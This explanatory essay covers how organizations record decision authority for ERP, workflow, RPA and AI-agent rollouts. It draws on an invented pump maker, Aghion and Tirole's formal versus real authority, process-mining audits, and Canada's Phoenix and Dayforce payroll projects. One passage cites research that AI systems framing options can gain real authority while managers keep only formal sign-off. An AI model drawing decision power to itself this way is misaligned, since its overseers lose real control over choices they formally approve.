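# What enterprise software rollouts teach about codifying decision authority before deploying AI agents

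## Decision authority and the software that needs it written down

Enterprise software runs an organization's common business functions, such as purchasing, payroll, accounts, stock and hiring. The best-known kind, enterprise resource planning (ERP), handles functions like these in one system with one database. Before an ERP system can process a purchase order, someone has to enter who may raise the order, who may approve it and up to what amount. Part of installing the software is therefore recording who has decision authority, which is the right to make a given decision and have others act on it.

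Organizations had to write down who could decide what when they adopted enterprise resource planning (ERP) software and workflow systems, which pass work from person to person in a prescribed order. They had to do it again for robotic process automation (RPA), in which scripts called bots follow fixed rules to operate existing software through its screens. Now they are handing work to AI agents, which use a language model to choose their own steps and act through other software. The earlier projects are relevant because people in an organization often make decisions differently from how its documents describe, and a software rollout is one of the few occasions when anyone has to compare the two.

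### An invented company

At Northmere Pumps, an invented manufacturer, buyers may approve purchases up to $5,000, plant managers up to $50,000, and the finance director anything above that. The rule has no provision for urgency, though most of the orders that cause trouble are urgent. For example, a bearing fails, a supplier misses a delivery, and a production line will stop on Thursday unless a part arrives.

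On such days the buyers phone the senior scheduler, who plans what each line makes and when. She has no authority to approve anything. If she tells the buyer that the line can make something else until Monday, the buyer drops the request. If she says the part cannot wait, the buyer enters an order for $12,000 and mentions her name to the plant manager, who approves it within minutes. The purchasing system then shows a valid request from the buyer and a valid approval from the plant manager. It doesn't record the scheduler's part in the order or any of the requests she turned away.

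### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In an organization that runs on enterprise software, formal authority is the decision authority recorded in policies, job descriptions and system permissions. Real authority belongs to whoever controls the outcome, with or without the right to decide. Northmere's plant manager has formal authority over the $12,000 order, and the scheduler has real authority over it. Hers is also hidden authority, meaning real authority that no document or system records. An engineer whose signed report settles which machine the company buys has real authority that isn't hidden.

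Aghion and Tirole argue that a person with the right to decide may let someone else do it because that person has information she lacks. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one is so bad that nobody would choose without knowing which is which. The superior has probability E of learning what each project is worth, the subordinate has probability e, and each can raise that probability by putting in more effort. The superior's favourite project earns her a profit B. The subordinate's favourite earns her, on average, only a fraction α of B, so α measures how well his aims serve hers.

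Suppose the superior holds the formal right. When she is informed, she picks her own favourite. When she is not informed and he is, she accepts his proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice could be worse than nothing. When neither is informed, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigation. The second term is the one that matters here. With probability (1 − E)e the subordinate decides and the superior signs. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it involves no negligence: given what she knows, signing is her best choice.

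Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Say that a plant manager at Northmere independently knows the state of the lines for one urgent order in ten, and the scheduler for nine in ten. The scheduler's view then settles 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the orders, and the plant manager's settles 10%. The formal right affects the outcome only when both are informed, which happens for 9% of orders, and then only if they disagree. If they would agree four times in five, transferring the right from the manager to the scheduler would change fewer than two orders in a hundred, provided that both went on investigating as much as before. (Northmere is a little messier than the model, since the buyer submits the request. The record therefore credits the initiative to the wrong person.)

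Aghion and Tirole also show when real authority tends to shift to subordinates. A superior with many subordinates has less time to learn about each one's work, so E falls. Urgency has a similar effect when the superior starts investigating only after the proposal reaches her and each day of delay reduces profit. The sooner the opportunity expires, the less she investigates before signing, and if she trusts the subordinate's aims enough, she signs without investigating at all. An urgent purchase order sent to a busy plant manager meets both conditions.

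The scheduler's position has advantages as well as drawbacks. In the model, the subordinate investigates because he expects to get his way, so the more often his superior intervenes, the less reason he has to find anything out. If a plant manager began checking every urgent order himself, the scheduler might stop walking the lines each morning. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best to keep its superiors somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded superior can credibly promise not to interfere. They also find that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's will withhold information for fear that she will use it to overrule him. People with hidden authority may therefore have a reason not to reveal that they have it.

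Aghion and Tirole's argument is theoretical, and they concede that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find because real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, checking whom past decisions favoured, or counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. The count can miss cases, they warn, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. At Northmere, the count would be zero for the scheduler, who never enters a request.

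### How organizations write authority down

Organizations usually write down decision authority in a delegation schedule, a table stating which role may approve which kind of decision, up to what limit. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Approval Authority Schedule Policy* (2013) is typical. A manager or department chair may approve goods and non-consulting services up to $25,000, and a dean or assistant vice president up to $100,000. Purchases up to $1 million need approval from one of the president, a vice president and the board secretary; those up to $5 million need two of them; and larger ones need a board resolution and one of them. A manager's limit drops to $5,000 for consulting services. The university has built the schedule into its financial system as a preset hierarchy of approvals, with the qualification "unless otherwise delegated", which allows arrangements that the table does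 not show.

Schedules of this sort normally refer to positions. The *Delegation of Authorities* of Canada's federal prosecution service (PPSC) assigns levels of authority to positions, and expressly not to individuals, so that the document remains valid when staff change. This convention works less well at a place like Northmere, where the scheduler's influence comes from what she in particular knows, and the next person in her position might have none of that influence.

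At an approval step, work stops until someone with the right role accepts or refuses it. Under the University of Colorado's *Guidance on Fiscal Roles and Approval Authority*, the person who approves a reimbursement must have authority over the requester and be in a position to deny the request. This is a sensible test, and Northmere's plant manager passes it for any buyer's order. But an authority schedule can't settle whether he would ever refuse an order that the scheduler had backed.

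Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person may carry out incompatible steps, such as creating a supplier record and paying that supplier. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, sets the rule for federal bodies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). Under these standards, managers should have different people authorize a transaction, record it, review it, and handle the money or goods. GAO acknowledges that employees can get around the rule by colluding, and that a small office may have too few people to divide the work, in which case its managers have to design some other check.

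Software enforces schedules and segregation of duties mainly through role-based permissions. In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) set out a scheme they hoped vendors would share. Administrators attach permissions to roles and assign users to roles, and users get permissions only through their roles. When a buyer becomes a plant manager, an administrator changes one role assignment instead of editing individual permissions. Senior roles can inherit the permissions of junior ones.

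Segregation of duties then becomes a constraint that no user may hold n or more roles from a given set. If the set contains the role that requests spending and the role that approves it, and n is 2, nobody can hold both. Ferraiolo and colleagues also count inherited roles. Otherwise, a plant manager whose role inherited the buyer's could order a pump and approve the order himself.

These instruments all record who may approve a decision, but none has a place to record whose word other people wait for. The scheduler could have no permissions in Northmere's purchasing system and still have the same influence. Segregation of duties fares worst, because it depends on two people judging separately. At Northmere, one person requests and another approves, as the rule requires, but both act on the same phone call.

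### What each kind of software requires in advance

The four kinds of software differ in how much people must decide before the software runs. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places automation on a continuum based on how much designers decide in advance about the "what" and the "how" of a task, and how much the system works out while running. The table applies the same idea to decision authority.

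| Software | What people must specify before it runs | What they can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| ERP | Shared records such as accounts and suppliers; roles and permissions; approval limits | How an approver reaches a decision, and whom the approver asks first |
| Workflow system | The activities, their order, the conditions for starting and ending, and the role that performs each | The judgement inside each human step; whatever people do outside the system |
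| RPA | The screens and fields to use, and a fixed rule for every choice the bot makes | Exceptions, meaning cases that the written rules do not cover, or cover wrongly |
| AI agent | A goal, the tools and data the agent may use, and whatever limits the organization chooses to set | The steps, their order, and the treatment of cases that nobody foresaw |

An ERP system needs the delegation schedule in a form that a computer can apply. Under Ohio State University's *Signature Authority Guidance*, for example, approval roles in Workday, the university's ERP system, cover purchase requisitions above $2,500, or above $200 in a high-risk category. Department leaders' own requests go up to unit leaders. These rules set out in detail who approves a request, but not how the approver should weigh it.

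Workflow systems also define the order of activities. The Workflow Management Coalition's *Terminology & Glossary* (1999), an industry body's attempt at common terms, says a process definition contains a network of activities and their relationships, criteria for starting and ending the process, and information about each activity, including its participants. Designers may identify participants by role. Manual activities can appear in the definition, but the system does not manage them. The call to Northmere's scheduler could have been included as a manual activity if the designers had known about it.

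RPA depends the most on written rules. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026), following earlier work by the process researcher Wil van der Aalst and colleagues, describes a bot as working on the surface of existing software without understanding the process behind it. Someone therefore has to write the rules for everything the bot does, and even a new page layout can force people to reconfigure it. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), a study comparing RPA with agents in healthcare, cites research in which agents coped better with changing screens, though they may use more computing resources.

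With an AI agent, the organization can specify far less and still get a working system. What it does specify concerns the agent's authority or its autonomy, which people often confuse. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), on supply chains, distinguishes authority, which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, how independently it makes them. An agent that places orders under $500 without supervision has little authority but a lot of autonomy.

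In practice the categories overlap. Many RPA and workflow platforms now offer ready-made blocks that call an AI agent, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), and most of the enterprise deployments that *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* draws on were workflows in which a model handled some of the steps. Designers of such a hybrid still have to write down the order of work, but they no longer have to write down the rule for a step they hand to the model. A decision like the scheduler's would fall within such a step.

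An AI system can also gain real authority that nobody granted it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to systems that draw up the options and frame the trade-offs, and concludes that they can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. This conclusion rests on theory, because Park's experiments test how far models will shift their recommendations under pressure. The theory may also apply only in part. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) observes that the classical accounts of decision rights largely predate modern AI and do not consider an AI model as one of the decision-makers. Aghion and Tirole's description of the superior as busy and short of information still applies directly, but their subordinate makes an effort because he wants his own project to win, and it is unclear what would correspond to that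 in a language model.

To put a bot on urgent orders, Northmere would need a written rule for urgency, and whoever tried to write it would sooner or later have to ask the buyers how they tell. To put an AI agent on them, Northmere could give it a goal (keep the lines running), access to the purchasing system, and the plant manager's $50,000 limit. The agent could be ordering parts the same afternoon, even if nobody had mentioned the scheduler. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that human judgement used to make up for such gaps between documented and practised authority, and that agents remove it.

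Does installing software reveal a role like the scheduler's? The company might instead copy its purchasing rule into the new system and leave her role as it was, unless the system itself shifts authority to someone else. And must Northmere identify her role before an agent takes over the urgent orders, or can it start the agent under tight limits and learn about her role from what goes wrong?

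## Finding out who really decides

Northmere's written policies don't show that the scheduler settles urgent orders. Codifying decision authority therefore begins with an inventory of the decisions people make in a process and who holds formal and real authority over each. Northmere's entry for urgent orders would state the decision (buy the part now or wait), the event that prompts it, the formal approver (the plant manager), the person who usually decides in practice (the scheduler), and the evidence that she does. That evidence can come from documents, mapping workshops, event logs and interviews, which will sometimes conflict.

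Listing decisions works better than listing screens or job titles. The single approval screen in Northmere's purchasing system covers at least two decisions: whether the line needs the part this week and whether the price is acceptable. The scheduler decides whether the part is needed, but the plant manager may well decide on the price by himself. An inventory that treated these as one decision would list the wrong person for one of them.

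### Documents

Delegation schedules, job descriptions, written procedures and the permission tables in existing software are easy to collect and supply the formal side of each entry. Comparing them can also reveal conflicts before any interviews. Shariff illustrates this with an invented consumer-goods company that sells in several countries. Its policy lets a country manager approve discounts of up to 10% of list price. Larger discounts need approval from the regional commercial director, and those above 25% also need approval from the finance department.

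Desk research can uncover two of the faults in Shariff's example. First, sales staff calculate the discount percentage from the list price, while finance staff calculate it from the net price after standard terms. If the list price is $100, standard terms bring it down to $90, and a customer asks for $84, sales counts a 16% discount and finance counts just under 7%, so only sales would send the deal to the director for approval. Second, the permissions in the sales system still refer to the previous director, so the software would stop the new one from approving deals that the policy allows her to approve.

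The remaining faults do not appear in the documents. The previous director now has a neighbouring job with no authority over prices, but the sales teams trust him and still take their difficult cases to him. People approve urgent deals by phone or email and enter the approvals in the system afterwards. Someone who compared the policy with the permission table would correct the director's name and conclude that nothing else was wrong.

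### Mapping workshops

In a mapping workshop, the people who do the work trace a process together, step by step, and draw what they find. Ruthanne Huising's paper *Moving off the Map* follows employees on organizational change teams who built detailed maps of their own organizations' operations. They had assumed those operations were deliberately designed and fairly stable. From the maps, they learned that their colleagues were continually producing the organization through their interactions.

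*The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, a One Useful Thing blog post, reports that the teams found whole processes whose outputs nobody used, work that several groups were duplicating, and semi-official routes for getting things done. Of these, the semi-official routes are the closest to hidden authority. Some team members hoped that one or two people at the top already knew about the problems, but they were often disappointed. When one manager walked the chief executive through the map, the chief executive put his head on the table and said, in coarser words, that it was worse than he had imagined. A senior executive's signature on a map of decision authority is therefore weak evidence that the map is right. The post also raises the question of whether AI will make such mapping unnecessary.

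Mapping also changed what the team members wanted to do. Many had held central operational jobs, which they came to see as less effective than they had believed, and even as helping to perpetuate the organization's inefficiencies. Huising describes them as both alienated and empowered. They chose to leave for peripheral roles in organizational change, where they felt able to work on the whole organization. This can benefit a company planning a rollout, but the employees who best understand how a process works may no longer want to run it.

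Huising's inductive study of employees' experiences covered operations in general, not just approval rights. It gives good reason to expect that mapping will reveal undocumented ways of working, but it doesn't show how many of them will concern who may approve what.

A team at a company called Cedarwood applied the method directly to decisions. According to O'Reilly's *Diagnosing the Problem*, the team followed a series of decisions on matters such as strategy, pricing and staffing through the company, recorded how long each participant was involved and with what result, and used these records to map them. The maps showed that too many people were taking part and that minor decisions were going up the hierarchy along with major ones. Following real decisions has an advantage over asking a roomful of people to describe the process, because people tend to describe the ordinary case, and the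 scheduler matters most on unusual days.

The meeting can also leave out the person who really decides. Northmere's organizers would invite the people with a step in the purchasing process, and the scheduler has none. The buyers know about her, but they might hesitate to say in front of the plant manager that he approves whatever she backs. She might not volunteer it either. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, discussed earlier, someone in her position could have a reason to keep quiet.

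### Event logs

An event log is the software's record of who did what to which item, and when. Many ERP systems create one automatically. Process mining techniques use this log to reconstruct what happened in each case. Here are two invented orders from Northmere's log, each for more than a buyer may approve alone.

| Order | Activity | User | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | Create order | Buyer A | Tuesday 09:02 |
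| 4471 | Approve order | Plant manager | Tuesday 09:06 |
| 4471 | Send to supplier | Buyer A | Tuesday 09:10 |
| 4488 | Create order | Buyer B | Wednesday 14:05 |
| 4488 | Send to supplier | Buyer B | Wednesday 14:20 |
| 4488 | Approve order | Plant manager | Wednesday 15:45 |

An analyst groups the rows by order and sorts each group by time to get a trace of each order. She can count the traces to see which routes orders actually take (process discovery), or check each trace against the prescribed route (conformance checking). Northmere's rules require an order to be created, approved and then sent. Order 4471 conforms, but on order 4488 the buyer committed the company to the purchase 85 minutes before the plant manager approved it. An auditor who checked only that each order had an approval from the right person would pass both.

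The log is useful to auditors partly because the people they audit do not write it. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, give the example of an invoice that Mike enters on February 12 with a posting date of February 10 and a value of $100. Twenty minutes later, John changes the value to $120, and a minute after that he signs the invoice. The finished invoice shows a signed $120 charge dated February 10. Only the log shows that Mike entered it on February 12 for $100 and that John raised the amount just before signing.

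Building a usable log takes judgement. ERP systems scatter the data over many tables, so the analyst has to choose which activities count and what a "case" is. At a European financial services company, Jans and colleagues interviewed people who knew the purchasing process and settled on seven activities, from creating the order to paying for it. They treated each line of an order as a case. This was a compromise, because each payment refers to a line, but employees sign and release whole orders in the company's SAP system. Using whole orders would have made approvals simpler to follow but payments harder to trace.

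In that company's data, 3,066 order lines followed the same route from creation through signature and release to invoice and payment, with no record that the goods had arrived. These payments may have been allowed, because the system let employees switch off the goods receipt requirement for a given line. Interpreting a trace therefore requires knowing which rule and settings applied at the time. Jans and colleagues recommend testing whether people followed the prescribed sequence even where the software is supposed to enforce it, because someone may have relaxed the control for a while and then restored it.

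The best-known test of process mining against ordinary auditing used purchasing data from a leading global bank. *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014) found numerous transactions that an auditor would want to know about, including payments without approval, breaches of segregation of duties and breaches of the bank's own procedures. The bank's internal auditors had examined the same data by conventional means and missed them. *Process mining of event logs in internal auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2012), a conference paper, reports a similar result at a major European financial services provider, which may be the same company.

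Two differences in method help to explain the result. *The case for process mining in auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2013) points out that process mining covers every transaction, not just a sample. It also uses the order of events. A conventional search of the invoices can find a missing signature, but an order approved after it was placed looks normal until the analyst compares the times. The field study is strong evidence that a bank can have written approval rules, software and an audit department and still not know how often its staff depart from the rules. It is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because the researchers decided which transactions were relevant to an audit, and a relevant transaction may have an innocent explanation.

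In the process-mining company Fluxicon's *Case Study* series (2023), Jasmine Handler and Andreas Preslmayr of the City of Vienna describe an audit which found that 17% of all invoiced orders had no release. All of these were for office supplies, which did not need one. The audit also tested a rule that two people must release any order above €20,000. All but one of the orders complied. That order had two releases, but one of the two people was not authorized to release an order of that value. The auditors learned more about decision authority from this order than from the 17%, because it pointed to a possible weakness in the organization's internal controls.

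In a question-and-answer session on the BPM Conference website, Mieke Jans said that conformance checking produces more deviations than auditors can feasibly inspect by hand. They must either go back to sampling or find a partly automated way to separate tolerable deviations from real anomalies. Patterns across cases can help them choose where to start. *Process Mining of Event Logs* (2019), a later case study, picked out unusual routes, weekend activity and employees involved in several violations. In an inventory of decisions, a rule that half the staff break every week deserves attention before a single unusual case, because the frequent breach may be the real procedure.

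### Why a log shows who clicked and not who decided

Order 4471, the $12,000 order that the buyer entered after phoning the scheduler, has a perfect trace. Process mining would group it with the orders that need no further attention, along with every other order the scheduler settled, as long as the buyer and the plant manager clicked in the right sequence.

The reason is that the log starts only when someone uses the software. By 09:02 on Tuesday, the buyer had already heard that the part could not wait, and only the paperwork remained. Jans and colleagues concede that process mining will miss fraud that leaves no electronic trace, and it misses an honest phone call for the same reason. Analysts can also use the log's user column to map who passes work to whom. This is a good way to check segregation of duties, but the scheduler would not appear on the map.

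Logged times can also mislead. If people approve a discount by phone on Monday and enter it on Wednesday, the log shows Wednesday, and the person who entered it may not be the one who approved it. The log also doesn't show how much thought went into an approval. The plant manager took four minutes to approve order 4471, and the row would look the same whether he checked the state of the line, recognized a routine part at a familiar price, or saw the scheduler's name and clicked.

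The log is still the best place to find cases to ask about. An interviewer can use it to list, for example, all orders that a manager approved in under five minutes or all orders that a buyer marked as urgent, with the names of the people who handled them. The interviewer can then ask about a specific order, such as Tuesday's order for a bearing, rather than how purchasing works in general.

### Interviews and a measure of the gap

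Of the four sources, only interviews can uncover a decision made in an unrecorded phone call, but their usefulness depends on what is asked. A buyer asked who approves urgent orders will name the plant manager, which is correct but doesn't show who really decides. For the discount case, Shariff suggests asking country sales managers whom they would consult about a borderline discount, which they can answer without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The answers still depend on memory, and people may exaggerate their own part in decisions that went well.

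Shariff's *Authority Resolution Framework* measures the gap between documented and practised authority using interviews and two other instruments. The first takes a sample of past decisions, such as a year of discounts above 10%, and compares the approver in the system with the person who drove the decision according to emails and customer notes. This gives a divergence rate and shows whether real authority lies above or below the documented role. The second, organizational network analysis, uses records of meetings and correspondence to identify who is most central to communication, and compares that with the formal hierarchy. In the invented company, the interviews and both instruments point to the former director.

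The three results feed into a single score, which Shariff calls the DNA-Coefficient. Zero means that documented and practised authority match exactly. A sample record in the paper scores 0.52 and is labelled "actual-exceeds-documented". Before anyone uses a score, three people must confirm it independently. Someone from the business confirms that the policy is current, an engineer or architect confirms that the records are complete and undistorted, and someone from compliance, audit or risk confirms that the intended use is proportionate. The engineer's check would cover the Monday phone call with a Wednesday timestamp.

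Shariff's method is still an untested proposal, though a pilot is planned. Shariff recommends that the pilot use the decision records and a further instrument that covers who controls an AI agent's design. Leaving out network analysis is sensible on privacy grounds, because it involves going through employees' communications, and in places such as Germany an employer may first have to consult the works council that represents them. But the pilot would then not test whether the three instruments agree, and the discount example is persuasive because of that agreement.

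The composite score is also weak because Shariff gives no weights for combining the instruments, which measure slightly different things. Northmere's scheduler would be central in any communication network, even if she had no influence over purchasing, because planning production means talking to everyone. The divergence rate is easier to interpret because it is a share of actual decisions, which a sceptical manager can ask to see.

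### A count at Northmere

Suppose Northmere's plant managers approved 400 orders between $5,000 and $50,000 last year, 120 of them urgent and 280 routine. The log shows that a plant manager with the right approval limit approved every order, so the error rate under the formal rule is zero.

To find the real decider, the company needs a test that two interviewers would apply in the same way. They could ask whether the order would have gone ahead if the scheduler had said the part could wait. If not, and if the plant manager had no view of his own, the scheduler decided. Reconstructing each order takes time, so the interviewers take a random sample of 30 urgent and 30 routine orders and go through each with the buyer and the plant manager. They conclude that the scheduler decided 24 of the urgent orders and 3 of the routine ones.

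Adding these up gives 27 out of 60, or 45%, but that figure is too high, because urgent orders make up half of the sample and only 30% of the year's orders. Each group has to count in proportion to its size:

- Urgent: 24/30 × 120 = 96 orders
- Routine: 3/30 × 280 = 28 orders
- Total: 124 of 400, or 31%

In about 31% of the orders, the recorded approver was not the real decider. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is eight or nine percentage points. The difference between urgent and routine orders is more useful to Northmere than the total. Four-fifths of the urgent orders depend on someone with no formal authority, but only a tenth of the routine ones do, so the delegation schedule describes routine purchasing fairly well.

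The count leaves out the orders that the scheduler prevented. If the buyers noted each request they dropped after speaking to her and recorded five in a month, that would suggest about 60 a year. Including these, she would have settled 184 of 460 decisions, or 40%.

The result also depends on whom the interviewers believe. Suppose the plant manager says he had already decided on 5 of the 24 urgent orders, while the buyer says the manager was waiting for the scheduler's word. If the interviewers count only the 19 on which the two agree, the share of approved orders falls from 31% to 26%. More data from the purchasing system would not settle those five, since the two disagree about what the plant manager was thinking before he clicked.

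## Settling disputed authority and simplifying the rules before launch

Northmere's plant manager thinks urgent orders are his to decide, while the buyers treat them as the scheduler's, so their disagreement extends beyond the five orders. The inventory reveals this conflict, but someone with authority over both purchasing and production, such as an operations director, has to resolve it. She could give the scheduler a formal right to declare a part urgent, or tell the plant manager to check the lines himself and accept slower orders. If she does neither, whoever configures the software will probably copy the old rule into it.

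Only people with the authority to change a rule can simplify it. Northmere's director can drop an unneeded purchasing limit, but most of the Canadian government's pay rules come from agreements with unions, and no official can drop one alone. The government launched its Phoenix payroll system in 2016 with those rules largely unsimplified, and nobody was both informed and willing to stop the launch.

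### What Phoenix left out

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative* (2018), a study by the consultants Goss Gilroy, counts 22 employers within the federal public service, more than 80 collective agreements and more than 80,000 business rules. Some of these rules govern acting pay, the higher rate for someone temporarily doing a more senior job. To apply them, a payroll system needs the date the acting period began, the rate that applies, and the amount to add if the paperwork arrives late.

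Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs federal payroll, moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, while also replacing the 40-year-old software that paid employees in all 101 departments and agencies. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), centralization eliminated about 1,200 posts for pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. The new centre had 550 posts, 460 of them for advisers.

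Many experienced advisers did not move. By July 2015 an adviser at Miramichi could handle about 150 employees' files, compared with 184 under the old arrangement and 200 in the plan. The centre could therefore manage about 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already had. The executives in charge of Phoenix then sent it another 92,000 and still expected each adviser to handle 400 once the new software was running.

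The departments knew a good deal about complicated pay requests, but the lead department made little use of that knowledge. It never showed them a complete list of Phoenix's planned functions, so they could not approve the list. Six departments and agencies took part in the final testing by pay advisers, and four of them told the auditors that the criteria for passing a test were unclear.

In spring 2012 the contractor, IBM, put the cost of building and implementing Phoenix at C$274 million, but the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending and acts as the public service's employer, had approved only C$155 million. The executives didn't ask for more money. They removed or deferred over 100 functions, including retroactive acting pay, and planned to add them after every department had moved to Phoenix. Leaving out retroactive acting pay was in effect a decision about people's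 wages, but the departments that owed those wages had no say in it.

The lead department had also planned to pilot Phoenix in one department. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on February 24, 2016, and in the other 67 on April 21. The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that advisers were supposed to have by then. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the other 81 had failed testing and nobody had retested them.

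### Who could have stopped the launch

Several people and bodies were in a position to object. (In Canada, a deputy minister is the civil servant who heads a department, not a politician.)

| Who | Position | What they heard before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Three Phoenix executives | Formally responsible for the decision to launch | Failed tests, missing functions, security risks, departments' complaints |
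| Deputy minister of the lead department | The executives' superior, responsible for oversight | A briefing from the executives that everything was ready |
| Other deputy ministers | Responsible for paying their own staff, but with no role in governing Phoenix | Assurances that the lead department had solved the problems or had procedures for them |
| Treasury Board and its Secretariat | Approved the budget; advised on project reviews | A consultant's warning, but no request for more money |

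The lead department's deputy minister outranked the executives but learned about the project only through them. The executives or people who reported to them chaired ten of the eleven committees that dealt with Phoenix. The executives also sat on the eleventh, an external advisory committee, and passed its advice to the deputy minister. The department's files showed plans for four internal audits of Phoenix, but its internal auditors carried out none.

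Two outside reviews might have bypassed this arrangement. The lead department hired S.i. Systems to assess whether Phoenix was ready, but the executives had authority over the reviewers. The executives helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers recorded significant concerns about contingency plans, upgrades and security, but still concluded that the launch could go ahead on schedule.

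The Treasury Board Secretariat commissioned the other review from the consulting firm Gartner after departments raised concerns. On February 11, 2016, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and running the old and new systems side by side. The Secretariat passed the report to the lead department before the launch. The executives did not act on it and did not mention its warnings when they briefed the deputy minister a week later.

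Fourteen other departments, including some of the largest, also reported significant concerns in January 2016. One was that roles and responsibilities for Phoenix were unclear. At a January 29 meeting of an advisory committee that had no power to challenge the launch, the lead department assured more than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers that the problems were under control.

The deputy minister was close to rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because the reporting lines gave him little chance to learn the facts independently. But in their model the subordinate knows what he is proposing, whereas the auditors doubted that the executives fully understood the warnings they had received.

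Unlike Northmere's scheduler, the executives had formal as well as real authority, because the project's approval documents made them responsible for the launch. Yet nobody recorded a decision to launch, so the auditors could conclude only that the executives had "in effect" made it.

About 51% of employees had an error in their paycheques of April 19, 2017, up from 30% a year earlier. By the end of June 2017, the government had over C$520 million in outstanding pay errors, counting both underpayments and overpayments, and more than 494,500 unprocessed pay requests. CP24's *Federal government moving ahead with new pay system to replace Phoenix* (2025) puts spending on Phoenix since 2017 at C$3.5 billion or more. In a later statement, *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union, objects to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop reporting the costs publicly.

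Goss Gilroy interviewed almost 40 people, held workshops with over 100, and drew 17 lessons. The third is to give one minister and one deputy head accountability and authority for a government-wide change, and to put every other organization's role in writing. That lesson alone might have done little for Phoenix, where three executives in one department already controlled the launch. It also needs the fifth lesson, which is to have independent reviewers report directly to the accountable minister or deputy head, because neither can settle a dispute between departments without knowing about it.

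### Dayforce and the rules nobody can change alone

Canada is now replacing Phoenix and more than 30 human resources systems with a commercial product called Dayforce. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (March 2026) concludes that the Secretariat and the lead department were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money. But the auditors found slow progress on simplifying the pay rules before changing the software, a central lesson of Phoenix.

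The Secretariat and the unions agreed in 2018 on changes that made retroactive pay easier to process. In 2022 the Secretariat identified four more areas to simplify: acting pay, pay on promotion, payouts of unused leave, and a rule that employees must work ten days to qualify for certain allowances. By September 2025 it had made the unions a proposal on only the ten-day rule, and they had not accepted it. Pay centre staff still have to apply that rule by hand for each employee.

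Jacqueline Bogden, the government's chief human resources officer, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts in May that the Treasury Board does not have "exclusive authority" over rules in collective agreements, which it negotiates with 17 unions (*Evidence*, 2026). The board can change its own policies. For example, it brought executives' rules on carrying over leave into line with those for unionized staff, which allowed the pay centre to automate the work. Dayforce can meet about 5,000 of the new system's roughly 6,500 requirements without changes. For each of the other 1,500, officials have to decide whether to drop it, standardize it, renegotiate it or change the software.

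The lead department is changing the software for some of them so that slow negotiations do not delay the launch. The auditors counted three custom additions, known as cloud extensions, costing almost C$4 million a year. By May the number planned had risen to nine, compared with hundreds of customizations in Phoenix, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's briefing *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). The department has made more progress on procedures than the Secretariat has on negotiated rules. By September 2025 it had standardized the design of 191 of the 250 business processes that Dayforce requires.

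The backlog is another risk, because uncorrected errors could carry over into Dayforce. At the end of September 2025 the auditors counted 233,653 overdue transactions affecting 133,619 employees, and two-thirds of the transactions were over a year old. The department's dashboard had shown about 186,000 a few days earlier. The auditors' count was higher because they included time and transactions the department leaves out, such as time spent waiting for documents from other departments. By late March 2026 the dashboard figure had fallen to about 132,000.

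In January 2026 the department cut three years from the schedule, and it now aims to have everyone on Dayforce by March 2031. The auditors warned that this could leave less time for testing and for clearing the backlog. Officials told MPs that every function would be in place and tested before any department moved, and that they would run pay for more than 400,000 people in both systems and compare the results. They also said they would postpone a wave if the previous one went badly. The first three organizations are due to move in 2027–28.

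It is less clear whether Dayforce has the single accountable office that Goss Gilroy recommended. The lead department describes itself as the single project sponsor, but the Secretariat defines the requirements, negotiates the pay rules and co-chairs the senior committees. Turnover among senior officials could also weaken accountability, as it may have during Phoenix, when the lead department had three deputy ministers in seven years. *Official responsible for cleaning up Phoenix pay system fiasco announces departure* (Cimellaro, 2026) reported in March that the executive in charge of the move to Dayforce was leaving the public service.

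CBC News' *Decentralizing pay support part of post-Phoenix test runs* (2026) reported in May that the government was also trying a more decentralized approach to pay support as part of its move away from Phoenix.

The unions asked to discuss simplification in the current round of collective bargaining, so progress on it now depends partly on how the rest of the bargaining goes. The Public Service Alliance of Canada's *PA bargaining*, an update on talks for one group of employees, reports that the two sides were still "very far apart" after mediation on September 29–30.

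### The US Air Force and Birmingham

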